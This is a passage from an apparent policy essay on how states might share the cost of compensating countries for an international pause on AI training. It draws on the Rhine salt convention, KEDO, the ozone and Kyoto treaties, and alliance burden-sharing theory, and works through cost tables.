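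The Dutch at first wanted France to deal with its own salt. France replied that the mines could not afford it and that they were not the only polluters. In 1960 about 265 kilograms of chloride crossed the Dutch border every second. The Alsatian mines accounted for 85 of these, French and German soda works for 55 and coal mines in the German Ruhr for 45. The rest came from households and natural sources.

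During the 1960s talks, the Dutch negotiators informally dropped the polluter-pays principle and offered to share the cost. At a conference in 1972, ministers agreed on a plan to store some of the salt on land, which was expected to cost 100 million francs. The Netherlands would pay 34 percent, France and Germany 30 percent each, and Switzerland 6 percent.

According to Dieperink, these percentages reflected both how much each country polluted the river and how strongly it wanted less salt, though they weren't calculated from a formula. The Netherlands paid the most as the main victim, while France paid as the main polluter. Germany was both a victim and a polluter, since the salt harmed its northern waterworks and its own industry added to it. Paying also helped Germany avoid Dutch complaints about its discharges. Switzerland contributed mainly out of solidarity. The Netherlands would have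 paid far more under a pure beneficiaries-pay rule, and France would have had to pay for all the salt from its mines if only polluters paid.

The Dutch could justify their share on financial grounds alone. It was equivalent to about €5.2 million, while the researchers advising the negotiators had estimated the damage to the Netherlands at about €11 million.

The same percentages applied to each later version of the plan. The table gives the shares in millions of francs. The 1991 figures are the most the countries could owe.

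| Payer | Share, percent | 1972 plan | 1976 convention, first stage | 1991 protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 34 | 34.0 | 44.9 | 170 |
| France | 30 | 30.0 | 39.6 | 150 |
| Germany | 30 | 30.0 | 39.6 | 150 |
| Switzerland | 6 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 100.0 | 132.0 | 500 |

### Nineteen years to agree on where to put it

The 1972 plan failed because France could not find a suitable place for the salt. New studies put the cost of storage at about five times the original estimate, and the other governments refused to pay more. France then proposed a cheaper method, pumping the salt 1,800 metres underground, which the 1976 convention adopted for the first third of the reduction in salt discharges. Under Article 7 of the *Convention on the Protection of the Rhine Against Pollution by Chlorides* (University of Oregon), the other three countries would contribute fixed sums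 and France would cover the remaining expenses. France had tried to make them liable for any extra costs, but they refused.

The Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland paid soon after adopting the convention, to hurry France along. But residents and environmental groups in Alsace feared the salt would contaminate their groundwater. In December 1979 the French government decided not to submit the convention to parliament, where it expected to lose. The Netherlands recalled its ambassador. Switzerland took its money back in 1981, while the Dutch and Germans left theirs in Paris to show they had not given up on the convention.

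France ratified the convention in February 1984, more than five years after the other countries, according to the Dutch government's *Convention on the protection of the Rhine against pollution by chlorides*. Then the rock at one drilling site proved to absorb too little salt, and protesters occupied the other. From January 1987 France stored some of the salt at the mines instead and counted a factory's closure towards the rest of the first target.

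The next stage would have cost 816 million francs. In 1988 a Dutch minister refused to pay for it, because growers had become less dependent on Rhine water and she preferred to spend the money on tackling more dangerous chemicals. The Rhine ministers rejected this stage as too inefficient and too costly, according to *The Chlorides Convention* by the river's international commission (ICPR).

A cheaper deal followed in 1991. France would store salt only when the concentration at the Dutch border exceeded 200 milligrams per litre, and the countries would spend up to 400 million francs on this. They would spend another 100 million diverting salty water from a Dutch drinking-water lake. Much of the Dutch contribution could therefore go to a project in the Netherlands, which made the contribution easier to defend at home.

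Even then the payers got little for their money. Between 1991 and 1998 France stored an average of 3.8 kilograms of chloride per second, compared with the 60 the convention had aimed for. France and the Netherlands then disagreed about how much France should refund. The treaty priced storage at 61.5 francs per tonne, but France said it had actually cost 167.5 francs because so little was stored. The tribunal upheld the fixed price, and in 2004 France repaid 18.1 million euros.

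The river did become less salty, and the highest concentration at the Dutch border fell from 305 milligrams per litre in 1992 to 111 in 2007. Dieperink attributes most of the reduction to other causes, such as lower discharges from other mines and factories, and milder winters in which road crews spread less salt. The countries' promise not to increase their discharges probably helped, and it cost far less than storage. The last Alsatian potash mine closed in 2004.

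The Rhine states argued for decades about the method, the site and the total cost, but they kept the shares they had agreed on in 1972. This suggests that negotiators of a pause fund need percentages that every government will accept, but not an exact measure of each country's benefit. However, France received Dutch and German money upfront and held it for years without reducing its discharges, so a pause fund should pay each state only after inspectors have confirmed that it has complied.

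### Reactors and oil for North Korea

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle its graphite-moderated reactors, whose waste is relatively easy to turn into material for bombs. In return it would get two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bombs, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was complete.

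The oil was compensation in the ordinary sense, because it replaced energy that North Korea would lose by shutting down a reactor. The new reactors were worth far more than that. According to the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), the freeze covered a working reactor of 5 megawatts and two unfinished ones of 50 and 200 megawatts. The two replacements would produce 1,000 megawatts each, nearly eight times the combined capacity of the originals. North Korea could ask for so much because its neighbours badly wanted the freeze. A leading AI power could likewise base its claim on other countries' fear rather than on its own losses, and a fund that charged countries according to how much they benefit would make it easy to put a monetary value on that fear.

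The two reactors would cost about 4.6 billion dollars, more than the United States was willing to spend. It therefore insisted on an international consortium (Aoki 2017, *KEDO*), and in March 1995 it founded KEDO with South Korea and Japan. The members agreed on how to divide the cost only in July 1998.

South Korea promised 70 percent, or about 3.2 billion dollars, and Japan a fixed 116.5 billion yen, then worth about 1 billion dollars. The EU offered the equivalent of 75 million euros over five years. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the United States promised only to seek money for the oil. No one had promised the remaining 380 million dollars.

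These shares roughly matched how much each payer had to fear from North Korea, although nobody tried to calculate it. They did not match income, since South Korea agreed to pay about three times as much as Japan, whose economy was around ten times the size.

South Korea also got other things for its money. It insisted on supplying its own reactor design, which North Korea at first rejected, and wanted a small group of members to make the decisions. Its state electricity company won the main contract. Nearly all the money spent on the project went to factories in South Korea and Japan, the two main payers, according to 38 North's *KEDO* (2021).

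KEDO also offered influence in return for funding. The EU received a seat on the executive board for its contribution. Russia wanted a seat but would not provide much money, and did not get one. China supported the agreement but stayed outside KEDO, although it borders North Korea and had an obvious interest in the result.

The wide membership helped governments defend the cost at home. American officials told Congress that South Korea and Japan were paying most of the bill, and Japan's foreign ministry expected the Japanese share to be easier to justify if more countries took part. A pause fund would also depend on showing each parliament that other countries were paying, which is a reason to announce all the contributions together.

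### What shortage of money did and did not cause

KEDO filled the gap in the reactor budget for a time. Japan covered 30 percent of the cost for the first two years and 22 percent after that. The EU and eight countries, including Australia, Qatar and Poland, made up the 8 percent difference, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The oil was a bigger problem. In January 1995 the American secretary of state told Congress that the project would cost the United States 20 to 30 million dollars a year, an estimate that was far too low. The Republican Party, which largely opposed the agreement, had just won both houses of Congress. By the end of July 1998 KEDO had delivered only 218,000 of the 500,000 tons due by 20 October. Japan put money into an account to cover late deliveries, which KEDO had to replace as soon as possible, but the oil still arrived late. North Korea complained and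 threatened to restart its nuclear programme.

Wit (1999), writing while the project was under way, listed both funding shortfalls and politics among KEDO's challenges, and politics ended the project. George W. Bush, who became president in 2001, was sceptical of the agreement. In 2002 the United States confronted North Korea over a secret programme to enrich uranium, and KEDO stopped delivering oil that December. Within weeks North Korea had expelled the international inspectors and announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. KEDO suspended construction a year later and cancelled the reactors in May 2006, saying that North Korea had failed to do what the supply agreement required. Brookings (2006) also points to American scepticism and declining support from the other governments.

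The financial and political causes are hard to separate completely. Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil partly because many in Congress disliked the agreement, and the late deliveries gave North Korea a grievance. If KEDO's members had divided the cost of the reactors in 1995 instead of 1998, the reactors might have been much closer to completion when Bush took office. The members would also have had to deal with North Korea's electricity grid, which could not have handled the new reactors. Upgrading it would have cost a billion dollars or more, and no member wanted to pay for that.

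KEDO had spent 1.56 billion dollars on the reactors by the time it cancelled them, and 1.13 billion of that was South Korean, according to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*. North Korea also kept about 44.5 million dollars' worth of construction equipment and facilities. South Korea could not recover what it had spent on foundations, but KEDO could stop the oil shipments within a month. Payers could stop yearly payments from a pause fund in a similar way, so they would lose little if a state broke its promise. But North Korea restarted its reactor soon after the oil stopped, and a state that lost its compensation could resume AI training just as quickly.

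### What a cut in risk is worth

Negotiators would need to put a value on safety to apply the beneficiaries-pay rule as a formula. Economists usually estimate this from how much people pay, or accept, for small changes in their risk of death. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in return for 1,000 dollars. On average, one of them will die as a result, and together they receive 10 million dollars. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will trade for small risks, so it doesn't imply that anyone would agree to die for 10 million dollars.

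Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, applied this method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million per statistical life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's output per person. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, that would justify spending about 5 percent of national output each year.

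Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. The 5 percent figure assumes that the spending removes the whole risk, so he also models mitigation that may work only partly. He concludes that spending at least 1 percent of output a year can be justified even if people care nothing about future generations. One percent of world output is about 1.26 trillion dollars, more than 12 times the illustrative fund.

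The illustrative fund would cost 0.079 percent of world output a year. By the same arithmetic, and assuming people everywhere valued their safety at the same multiple of income as Americans, a year of payments would break even if it reduced everyone's risk of death by about seven in a million. A government that put the total risk at one in a thousand, and thought a year of the pause would remove a tenth of it, would value that safety at about 15 times its share of the cost.

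This calculation probably overstates the fund's benefit. The value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about very small risks, but their wealth limits what they can pay to avoid a large one. The calculation should also count only the safety the fund added, which would be zero if the same states would have paused without it.

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones pointed out that AI might extend lives by curing diseases, and that people might accept a considerable risk of catastrophe in return. A pause would postpone such cures, so a country with a high death rate from diseases that AI might cure could gain less from the pause than other countries with the same population.

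### Lives protected or willingness to pay

Under Jones's method, a country's gain is

national gain = population × reduction in risk × value of a statistical life

If a rogue superintelligence would kill everyone, the pause reduces the risk of death by the same amount in every country. Each country's share of the payment then depends on the value negotiators assign to a statistical life there. Countries would pay in proportion to population if that value were the same everywhere, and roughly in proportion to GDP if it were the same multiple of each country's income per person.

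The table applies both versions to the illustrative fund. The population shares are based on United Nations projections for 2026, and the GDP shares are the same as in the plain income rule. The first two columns of figures are in billions of dollars a year, and the third shows each payer's population-based bill in dollars per thousand dollars of its output.

| Payer | By population | By GDP | Population-based bill per $1,000 of output |
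|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.8 | 3.6 | 3.95 |
| China | 17.0 | 16.4 | 0.82 |
| EU | 5.4 | 17.8 | 0.24 |
| United States | 4.2 | 25.2 | 0.13 |
| Japan | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.34 |
| All others | 54.1 | 33.5 | 1.28 |

Dividing the bill by population would cost every country about 12 dollars per inhabitant a year. India would owe more than four times as much as the United States, and about 30 times as much as a share of output. Bangladesh would owe about 2.1 billion dollars, over 200 times what it would owe on the UN scale. China would pay almost the same under either version, because its income per person is close to the world average.

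For dividing a bill, GDP is a more defensible measure than a count of lives, as long as nobody uses it to decide whose safety matters more. Valuing lives by income gives poor countries much smaller bills than counting every life equally, which works like a poll tax. The bills are smaller because willingness to pay depends on how much money people have. Valuing lives this way sounds offensive and less fair, but an Indian villager who would pay less than a Californian to avoid the same risk does not value life less.

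Negotiators could also choose an intermediate rule. If the value of a statistical life rose with the square root of income, the United States would owe about 1.3 times as much as India, compared with seven times as much under the GDP version. Comparisons between countries mostly suggest that the value rises roughly in line with income, or a little faster, which supports using the GDP version.

In this example, a GDP-based version of the beneficiaries-pay rule produces the same bills as the plain income rule. Under it, rich states pay because they have more to lose rather than because they can afford to, which may be easier to explain to voters who see no reason to subsidise American AI companies. The two rules would produce different bills if a pause protected some countries more than others. If the main danger were AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, a country that depended heavily on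 digital banking would gain more than others with the same GDP.

The United States would pay the most under the GDP version. By Jones's method, its own safety gain might exceed its losses, in which case it would need no compensation to join.

### Why states would understate their gain

Governments disagree widely about the danger, so negotiators might prefer to ask each one how much it values the pause. But *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, explains that safety from a rogue AI is a public good. Nobody can exclude a country from it, and one country's safety does not reduce another's. A state can therefore enjoy this safety without paying and hope that others will provide it.

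Suppose a country gains 60 billion dollars a year from the pause, all other countries together report gains of 440 billion, and the members divide a bill of 100 billion in proportion to the reported gains. If the country reported its gain honestly, it would pay 12 billion. If it reported only 30 billion, it would pay about 6.4 billion and get the same protection.

The other countries would have the same incentive to underreport their gains. If every country halved its report, the shares would not change and nobody would benefit. But if they all reported less than a fifth of their true gains, the total would fall below 100 billion dollars, and a pause worth 500 billion would appear to cost more than it was worth.

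The economist Paul Samuelson described this problem in general terms in 1954. It would be especially damaging to a pause, because the same estimates of risk would also affect when the pause should end. A government that wanted a smaller bill would have a reason to promote scientists who thought the danger was slight, so inspectors and other governments could no longer take its official advice at face value. States claiming large compensation would also have a reason to play down the danger, since admitting that they gained from the pause would weaken their claims.

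The Rhine dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether an estimate of a country's gain is honest or tactical. When the Dutch asked for less salt in the 1950s, France and Germany answered that the Dutch had a salt problem because they lived in a low-lying delta. Saying in 1988 that salt was no longer a priority helped the Dutch minister avoid a large bill, but Dutch growers really had reduced their use of river water. No outsider could have said exactly how much the Netherlands still stood to gain.

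Economists have designed ways to reward honesty. Under a method that Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, the members fix everyone's share of the cost, then ask each member how much it would gain or lose overall. If the answers add up to a gain, the project goes ahead. A member whose answer changes the decision pays an extra charge equal to the loss it causes the others, so it has no reason to exaggerate in either direction. Because the shares must be agreed at the start, the method could help states decide whether a pause was worth its cost, but not how to divide the bill. Several states could also defeat the method by coordinating their answers.

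KEDO used a simpler incentive, giving payers something that non-payers did not get. A pause fund could offer large contributors votes on its budget or places for their scientists in joint safety research. States would have some reason to pay more, although governments would probably object if rich countries could buy control over when the pause ended.

The most practical solution is to estimate each country's gain from its population and GDP instead of asking its government. These measures are rough, but a state can't lower them by claiming not to fear AI. Negotiators could then set fixed percentages that reflect both benefit and responsibility, as the Rhine ministers did. If half of each country's share depended on its GDP and half on its part of the world's AI compute, measured by where the chips went, the United States would owe $48.6 billion a year, China $13.2 billion and all other countries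 together $38.2 billion.

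## When the biggest loser is also the richest payer

The United States would owe the fund 48.6 billion dollars a year, but it would also have the largest claim on it. Whether it would gain overall depends on its net position, which is its compensation minus its contribution.

### Net positions under every rule

Suppose the fund raises an amount F and divides it among states in proportion to their losses. If a state bears a share l of the world's losses and owes a share s of the contributions,

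net position = F × (l − s)

The net positions of all states add up to zero, because the fund pays out exactly what it collects.

No reliable estimate exists of how the losses would be divided among countries, so this example assumes that they follow the destination of AI chips. That gives the United States 72 percent, China 10 percent and all other countries 18 percent. This rough proxy leaves out the sales that TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands would lose. It also makes no distinction between chips that could keep selecting advertisements and chips that could no longer train new models.

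On the UN scale, the United States would receive 72 billion dollars and pay 22 billion, a net gain of 50 billion. China would receive 10 billion and pay 20 billion, and the other countries would receive 18 billion and pay 58 billion. China would therefore fund 10 billion of the American gain, and the other countries would fund 40 billion.

The table repeats the calculation for the other rules, in billions of dollars a year. The last column assumes the United States bears only half the losses. That could happen if American cloud companies kept earning well from existing models while chip makers in Asia and Europe lost their customers.

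| Rule | United States | China | All others | United States with half the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular scale | +50.0 | −10.0 | −40.0 | +28.0 |
| UN peacekeeping scale | +45.8 | −13.8 | −32.0 | +23.8 |
| Ozone fund's payer list | +50.0 | +10.0 | −60.0 | +28.0 |
| Ozone list and China | +50.0 | −12.0 | −38.0 | +28.0 |
| GDP at market rates | +46.8 | −6.4 | −40.4 | +24.8 |
| GDP at PPP | +57.7 | −9.5 | −48.2 | +35.7 |
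| Population | +67.8 | −7.0 | −60.8 | +45.8 |
| Compute share | 0 | 0 | 0 | −22.0 |
| Nuclear formula, no cap | +4.5 | −0.9 | −3.6 | −17.5 |
| Nuclear formula with the cap, others cover the gap | +42.0 | −13.5 | −28.5 | +20.0 |
| Half GDP, half compute | +23.4 | −3.2 | −20.2 | +1.4 |
| Levy on four American investors | −28.0 | +10.0 | +18.0 | −50.0 |

The two ozone rows take only the list of payers from that fund and assume every state can claim compensation. The levy row counts payments by American companies as American contributions.

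Under a pure compute-share rule, the fund would collect 100 billion dollars and return to each country exactly what it had paid, so no country would receive any net compensation. That result depends on each country's share of the losses matching its share of the contributions. If the United States bore half of the losses but still paid 72 percent of the bill, it would pay 22 billion dollars a year more than it received.

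Under all the rules based on income or population, most of the money goes to the United States. Richard Zeckhauser, an economist at Harvard, observed that in climate talks each nation promotes principles that favour itself (Zeckhauser, in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*). On these figures, an American negotiator would argue for a charge by population, on the principle that every human life counts equally, because it leaves the United States 67.8 billion dollars ahead. China would defend the ozone fund's list, and most other governments would like a levy on American companies.

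### The participation condition

A state that joins a pause also gains safety and bears its own losses. It has a reason to join if

safety gain − loss + net position ≥ 0

This compares a pause with no pause. That is the right comparison for the United States and China, because a pause would soon fail if either stayed out. A small country faces a different choice, since other countries might well pause without it.

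Suppose the pause causes losses of 100 billion dollars a year and the world values the added safety at 200 billion. If each country's gain is proportional to its GDP, the United States gets about 26 percent, China 17 percent and the other countries 57 percent. The American and Chinese shares are slightly higher than in the earlier GDP table because that table's national figures were older than its world total. The amounts in the table are in billions of dollars a year.

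| | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 52 | 34 | 114 |
| Loss | 72 | 10 | 18 |
| Result without a fund | −20 | +24 | +96 |
| Net position on the UN scale | +50 | −10 | −40 |
| Result with the fund | +30 | +14 | +56 |

The pause is worth twice what it costs, but without compensation the United States would lose 20 billion dollars and would refuse. China and the other countries would together gain 120 billion, so they could cover that loss and still be 100 billion better off than without a pause.

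The United States would join without payment if the world gained at least about 277 billion dollars from the pause, because its 26 percent share would then cover its loss of 72 billion. If the world gain is below 100 billion, the pause costs more than it is worth, and no fund can change that because transfers only move money between countries. Compensation therefore affects the outcome only when the world gain is between 100 and 277 billion dollars.

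A gain of 277 billion dollars a year is worth as much as lowering everyone's risk of death by about 20 in a million, according to the method Charles Jones used for AI risk. A government that took a 10 percent chance of extinction at all seriously would value the pause at many times that amount. Finke assumes that states willing to negotiate any limits on AI would already see it as a danger comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s. If so, the United States might need no compensation by the time anyone drafted a treaty.

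A government may enter talks because its voters are frightened or because it wants to slow a rival, even if it doesn't much believe in the danger itself. It may also change its mind, since Finke expects assessments of AI to shift faster than those in most other fields. Finke recommends letting a state withdraw at four months' notice. With that right to withdraw, the participation condition would have to hold under each new administration as well as at signing.

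### Paying less than the full loss

If the fund covers every loss in full, a state only has to consider whether its safety gain exceeds its contribution. If each state's share of the contributions also equals its share of the gains, every state wants the pause exactly when it is worth more to the world than it costs. In the example, the GDP rule matches these shares, but the UN scale does not quite. Under the UN scale, China would pay 20 percent of the bill for 17 percent of the gain, so it would refuse any pause worth less than about 118 billion dollars to the world.

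Full compensation is also more generous than it needs to be. If the world gains 200 billion dollars, full compensation leaves the United States 30 billion ahead, when breaking even would be enough. Paying everyone 40 cents for each dollar of loss would require a fund of 40 billion dollars. The United States would receive 28.8 billion from the fund and contribute 8.8 billion under the UN scale, leaving it with the 20 billion it needs to break even. A rate that low would not be unusual, since the ozone fund's members recently approved between 41 and 57 percent of what their experts had asked for.

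But the right rate depends on figures that nobody can measure well. If the United States bore 50 percent of the losses instead of 72, its safety gain of 52 billion dollars would exceed its loss. Full compensation on the UN scale would then give the United States 28 billion dollars a year for a pause it would have made anyway.

The United States would not volunteer to accept the minimum either. The others would be better off paying anything up to 120 billion dollars than having no pause, which leaves a wide range to bargain over. *Funding global public goods* (Bayer and Urpelainen, 2012) models a recipient that demands money for a project that benefits everyone. In the model, donors tend to form a joint fund when they want similar things and their domestic politics allow generous spending, and the recipient then receives well above what it needed to go ahead. A pause fund might give the United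 States the same advantage.

### What the ozone treaty was worth to the United States

For the Montreal Protocol, the participation condition can be checked against estimates the US government had at the time. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, compares the ozone treaty with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change. He takes the Environmental Protection Agency's estimates for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars, from Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*.

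| | Treaty takes effect | United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

The expected benefits were 170 times the costs, so the condition held. The United States joined the ozone treaty without compensation and became the largest contributor to the ozone fund. For an AI pause to offer the same ratio, the United States would have to value the safety it gained at about 12 trillion dollars a year, well over a third of its annual output.

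Even if the United States had acted alone, its benefits would have been 65 times its costs, and it had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. But its cuts would have done less to protect the ozone layer as other countries used more of the chemicals. The agency expected the ozone layer to shrink by 50 percent by 2100 without controls, by 49 percent if only the United States acted, and by 1.2 percent under the treaty. An American pause on AI would lose its effect in the same way, but within months rather than decades, because competitors elsewhere would keep training models.

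The Protocol therefore needed developing countries, many of which did not think the cuts were worthwhile. Sunstein suggests this may have been partly because skin cancer, the best-known danger, mainly threatens people with light skin. Rich countries paid the developing countries to take part. In terms of the participation condition, states with large gains and small losses compensated states with small gains. In an AI pause, however, the country with the largest gain also has by far the largest loss.

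American companies helped keep the expected cost of the ozone treaty low. An executive of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had once told the Senate that the link between CFCs and ozone loss was "purely speculative". In 1986, after progress on substitutes, the company supported an international freeze on CFC emissions. DuPont could hope to sell the replacement chemicals around the world, whereas an AI developer would have only its existing models to sell during a pause.

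### Kyoto and payment in permits

The Kyoto Protocol looked like a bad deal to American officials. According to Sunstein, several influential studies found that the United States would lose on balance even if every party complied. An article published by the Cato Institute puts the American share of the worldwide cost at half or more, although the country produced only about a quarter of the world's greenhouse gases. Nobody offered to compensate the United States, and it never ratified the treaty.

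Both decisions fit the participation condition, but two treaties chosen for their contrast are not a strong test. According to the editors' summary of Sunstein's 2008 version of the article, Daniel Magraw thought the comparison understated important differences between the two problems. He also doubted that cost-benefit analysis was reliable.

The ozone figures support his second objection. Sunstein also gives rough worldwide totals, based on a Canadian study, that put the treaty's benefits at about 1.1 trillion dollars through 2060. The American agency's estimate for the United States alone was three times as large, mostly because it counted deaths prevented as far ahead as 2165 and gave them considerable weight. Officials who disliked the treaty could have picked an earlier end date and found much smaller benefits.

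Sunstein claims only that governments act on the costs and benefits they perceive. Members of the Reagan administration disagreed about the ozone treaty until a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that the lives the treaty would save far outweighed its costs. A similar American study of AI risk might do more than a compensation fund to bring the United States into a pause.

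A treaty can also compensate states without paying them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains that Russia and other former communist countries joined Kyoto because it gave them more emission rights than they needed. Russia's emissions in 2005 were 28.7 percent below its limit, so it had a large surplus to sell. Russia's ratification brought the treaty into force, but countries that bought the surplus could meet their targets without anyone cutting emissions.

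Negotiators of a pause might do the same for the United States, perhaps by letting its companies finish training runs they had already started. This would cost the other governments no money. But Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require substantial cuts, all at once. An exemption would help attract the United States, but the pause would then restrict less AI development.

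### Who deserves compensation

What the United States deserves is a separate question from what would persuade it. One position is that the fund should compensate every loss at the same rate, wherever it occurs, because the treaty would forbid the same training runs to everyone and an investor in a Texas data centre would lose as much as an investor in a Shanghai one. But some of the money paid to the United States would come from much poorer countries.

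In an AI pause, the country most likely to need payment is the richest, so a fund that pays it enough to join will look unfair. Climate economists have usually not faced this problem. *Side Payments or Exemptions*, an article on climate treaties, explains that the payments needed to secure cooperation also serve fairness if the countries that need them are developing ones.

Others would deny all claims by rich states, as the ozone fund does. They can argue that the United States can absorb its losses and that its companies created much of the danger. If only China and the remaining countries could claim, the fund would need at most 28 billion dollars, and less if it also excluded Japan and the rich countries of Europe. Under the ozone fund's percentages, the United States would pay 6.2 billion of that in addition to bearing its own 72 billion loss. If the world gained 200 billion dollars,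 this payment would raise the United States' net loss from 20 billion to 26 billion.

Under a third position, the leading powers would bear their own losses and cover everyone else's. The fund would then need only 18 billion dollars. Split 72 to 10, that would cost the United States 15.8 billion and China 2.2 billion. The same two states would pay under the MIRI draft's funding clause. No poor country would pay, and nobody would have to audit American and Chinese companies' claims, which would be the largest and hardest to check.

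Most writers on sharing the gains from AI also expect money to flow from the leading powers to other countries. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) suggest that states with frontier AI companies could share computing power, access to models or part of the profits with countries that follow safety rules. During a pause, sharing chips would make the limits harder to police, but access to existing models would be cheap to provide. The United States could pay part of its 15.8 billion in model access. Dennis, Manning and colleagues also warn that wider access can spread dangerous capabilities, and that powerful states may use such offers to coerce weaker ones.

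The next table shows the net gain or loss for each of the three groups under each arrangement, counting safety, losses and transfers, if the world gains 200 billion dollars. Figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Arrangement | Size of fund | United States | China | All others | World gain at which the United States joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fund | 0 | −20.0 | +24.0 | +96.0 | 277 |
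| All losses in full, UN scale | 100 | +30.0 | +14.0 | +56.0 | 85 |
| 40 percent of all losses, UN scale | 40 | 0 | +20.0 | +80.0 | 200 |
| No claims by rich states, ozone list | 28 | −26.2 | +34.0 | +92.2 | 301 |
| Leading powers finance the others | 18 | −35.8 | +21.8 | +114.0 | 338 |

The last arrangement costs the United States the most, but it raises the threshold only from 277 to 338 billion dollars. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty about the gain, which could easily exceed a trillion dollars by Jones's method. An American government convinced enough to pause without payment would probably also be willing to finance the other countries' losses. One that was not convinced would refuse even without the extra 15.8 billion dollars in cost.

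### Why large members carry small ones

An older theory predicts that the largest state will voluntarily pay for everyone's safety. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, facing a common enemy. Each can buy defence at the same price, and whatever either buys protects both.

Suppose Big Atlantis would buy ten units of defence by itself and Little Atlantis would buy four. Once Big Atlantis has its ten, Little Atlantis has more protection than it would choose to pay for, so it buys nothing and Big Atlantis keeps buying ten. In a more realistic version, free protection leaves Little Atlantis richer, and it spends some of that gain on more defence. It then contributes something, but less than its proportionate share. The two countries also buy too little in total, because neither counts the benefit to the other.

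Olson and Zeckhauser tested this on NATO. In 1964 the United States spent 9 percent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 percent, and larger allies generally spent a higher percentage than smaller ones. Among 97 UN members in 1961, those with larger economies also tended to contribute more relative to their assessed shares. This no longer holds for the largest economy, the United States, which now owes the UN more than any other member.

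The theory also predicts that the pattern should disappear if members agree to split the cost of each addition in fixed percentages, because a small ally that pays 2 percent then gets a dollar of defence for 2 cents and has more reason to contribute. NATO already divided the cost of shared pipelines and depots this way. According to the paper's data for 1960, the United States had 63 percent of the allies' combined national income and 74 percent of their military spending, but paid 37 percent of the bill for shared facilities.

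This is a further reason to use assessed contributions instead of gifts. If contributions were voluntary, the EU, China and Japan would pay for most of the others, and even they would give too little. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) proved for a simple model that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing treaty. Depending on the problem, that number can be fewer than three or more than 200.

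The theory's limits matter more for the United States. It assumes that the price of safety is similar for every member, or at least does not rise with the value a member places on safety. In a pause, the price rises steeply with that value. The United States would gain more than any other single country but would also pay by far the most, so Big Atlantis would buy no safety if the world's gain were below 277 billion dollars.

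Some allies also spend for reasons of their own. Portugal spent 7.7 percent of its national product on defence in 1964, far more than its size would predict, because it was fighting to keep its colonies. Looking back on the paper, Zeckhauser added that the biggest member can sometimes press its partners into giving more, especially when the sums are small. In wartime, or when countries feel in extreme danger, an ally might not cut its own effort at all when others increase theirs. If governments saw AI as that kind of emergency, even small states might pay willingly.

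Olson and Zeckhauser also explain why a large member is in a weak bargaining position. Its threat to stop contributing is hard to believe because it would suffer most if it stopped. An American government that privately valued the pause at more than 72 billion dollars a year would be bluffing if it demanded compensation. But other governments could not be sure of that, and refusing the demand would risk losing the pause.

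The paper explicitly draws no moral conclusion from this. Small countries that contribute little are following their interests, just as large ones are, and Olson and Zeckhauser thought lecturing them about fair shares was useless and divisive. They wanted institutions that change what each country gains by paying.

### Which funds get paid

The table shows how well existing funds have done this. It omits the shipping charge because governments have not adopted it.

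| Fund | Payer list | Limit on one payer's share | Enforcement | Payment record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget | All 193 members | 22% | Loss of vote at two years' arrears | Most pay; the United States owes $1.31 billion |
| Ozone fund | 49 states | 22% | Trade sanctions under the treaty | Most of the money has arrived |
| EU budget | All 27 members | None, but five have discounts | EU law | Regular disputes over net payments |
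| NATO common funding | All 32 members | Negotiated; 14.9% for the United States | Political pressure | American threat to withhold in 2026 |
| Nuclear convention | 12 member states | UN rate plus 8 points | Untested | No accident has triggered it |
| Oil fund | Companies receiving over 150,000 tonnes | None now | Delayed compensation to public authorities | Companies have paid 98% |
| Rhine convention | Four states | Fixed shares of 6% to 34% | Arbitration | Early payment, then a partial refund |
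| KEDO | States that volunteered | None | None | Oil money arrived late |

Funds with few payers have worked best when those payers were not also the main claimants, as in the ozone fund. Lowering the largest payer's share has not made it reliable at either the UN or NATO.

What the payer gets for its money seems to matter more than the percentage it pays. The ozone treaty was a bargain for the United States, and the oil levy is tiny beside the value of the cargo. But both sums are so small that they are weak evidence of whether a government would keep paying 22 billion dollars a year.

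Barrett gives an example of enforcement that did work on the United States. In 2002 the country imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on American goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones would have begun. Canada, by contrast, ratified Kyoto, but by 2005 its emissions were 30 percent above its target. Barrett cautions that very severe trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The shipping talks showed that the United States can also make such threats.

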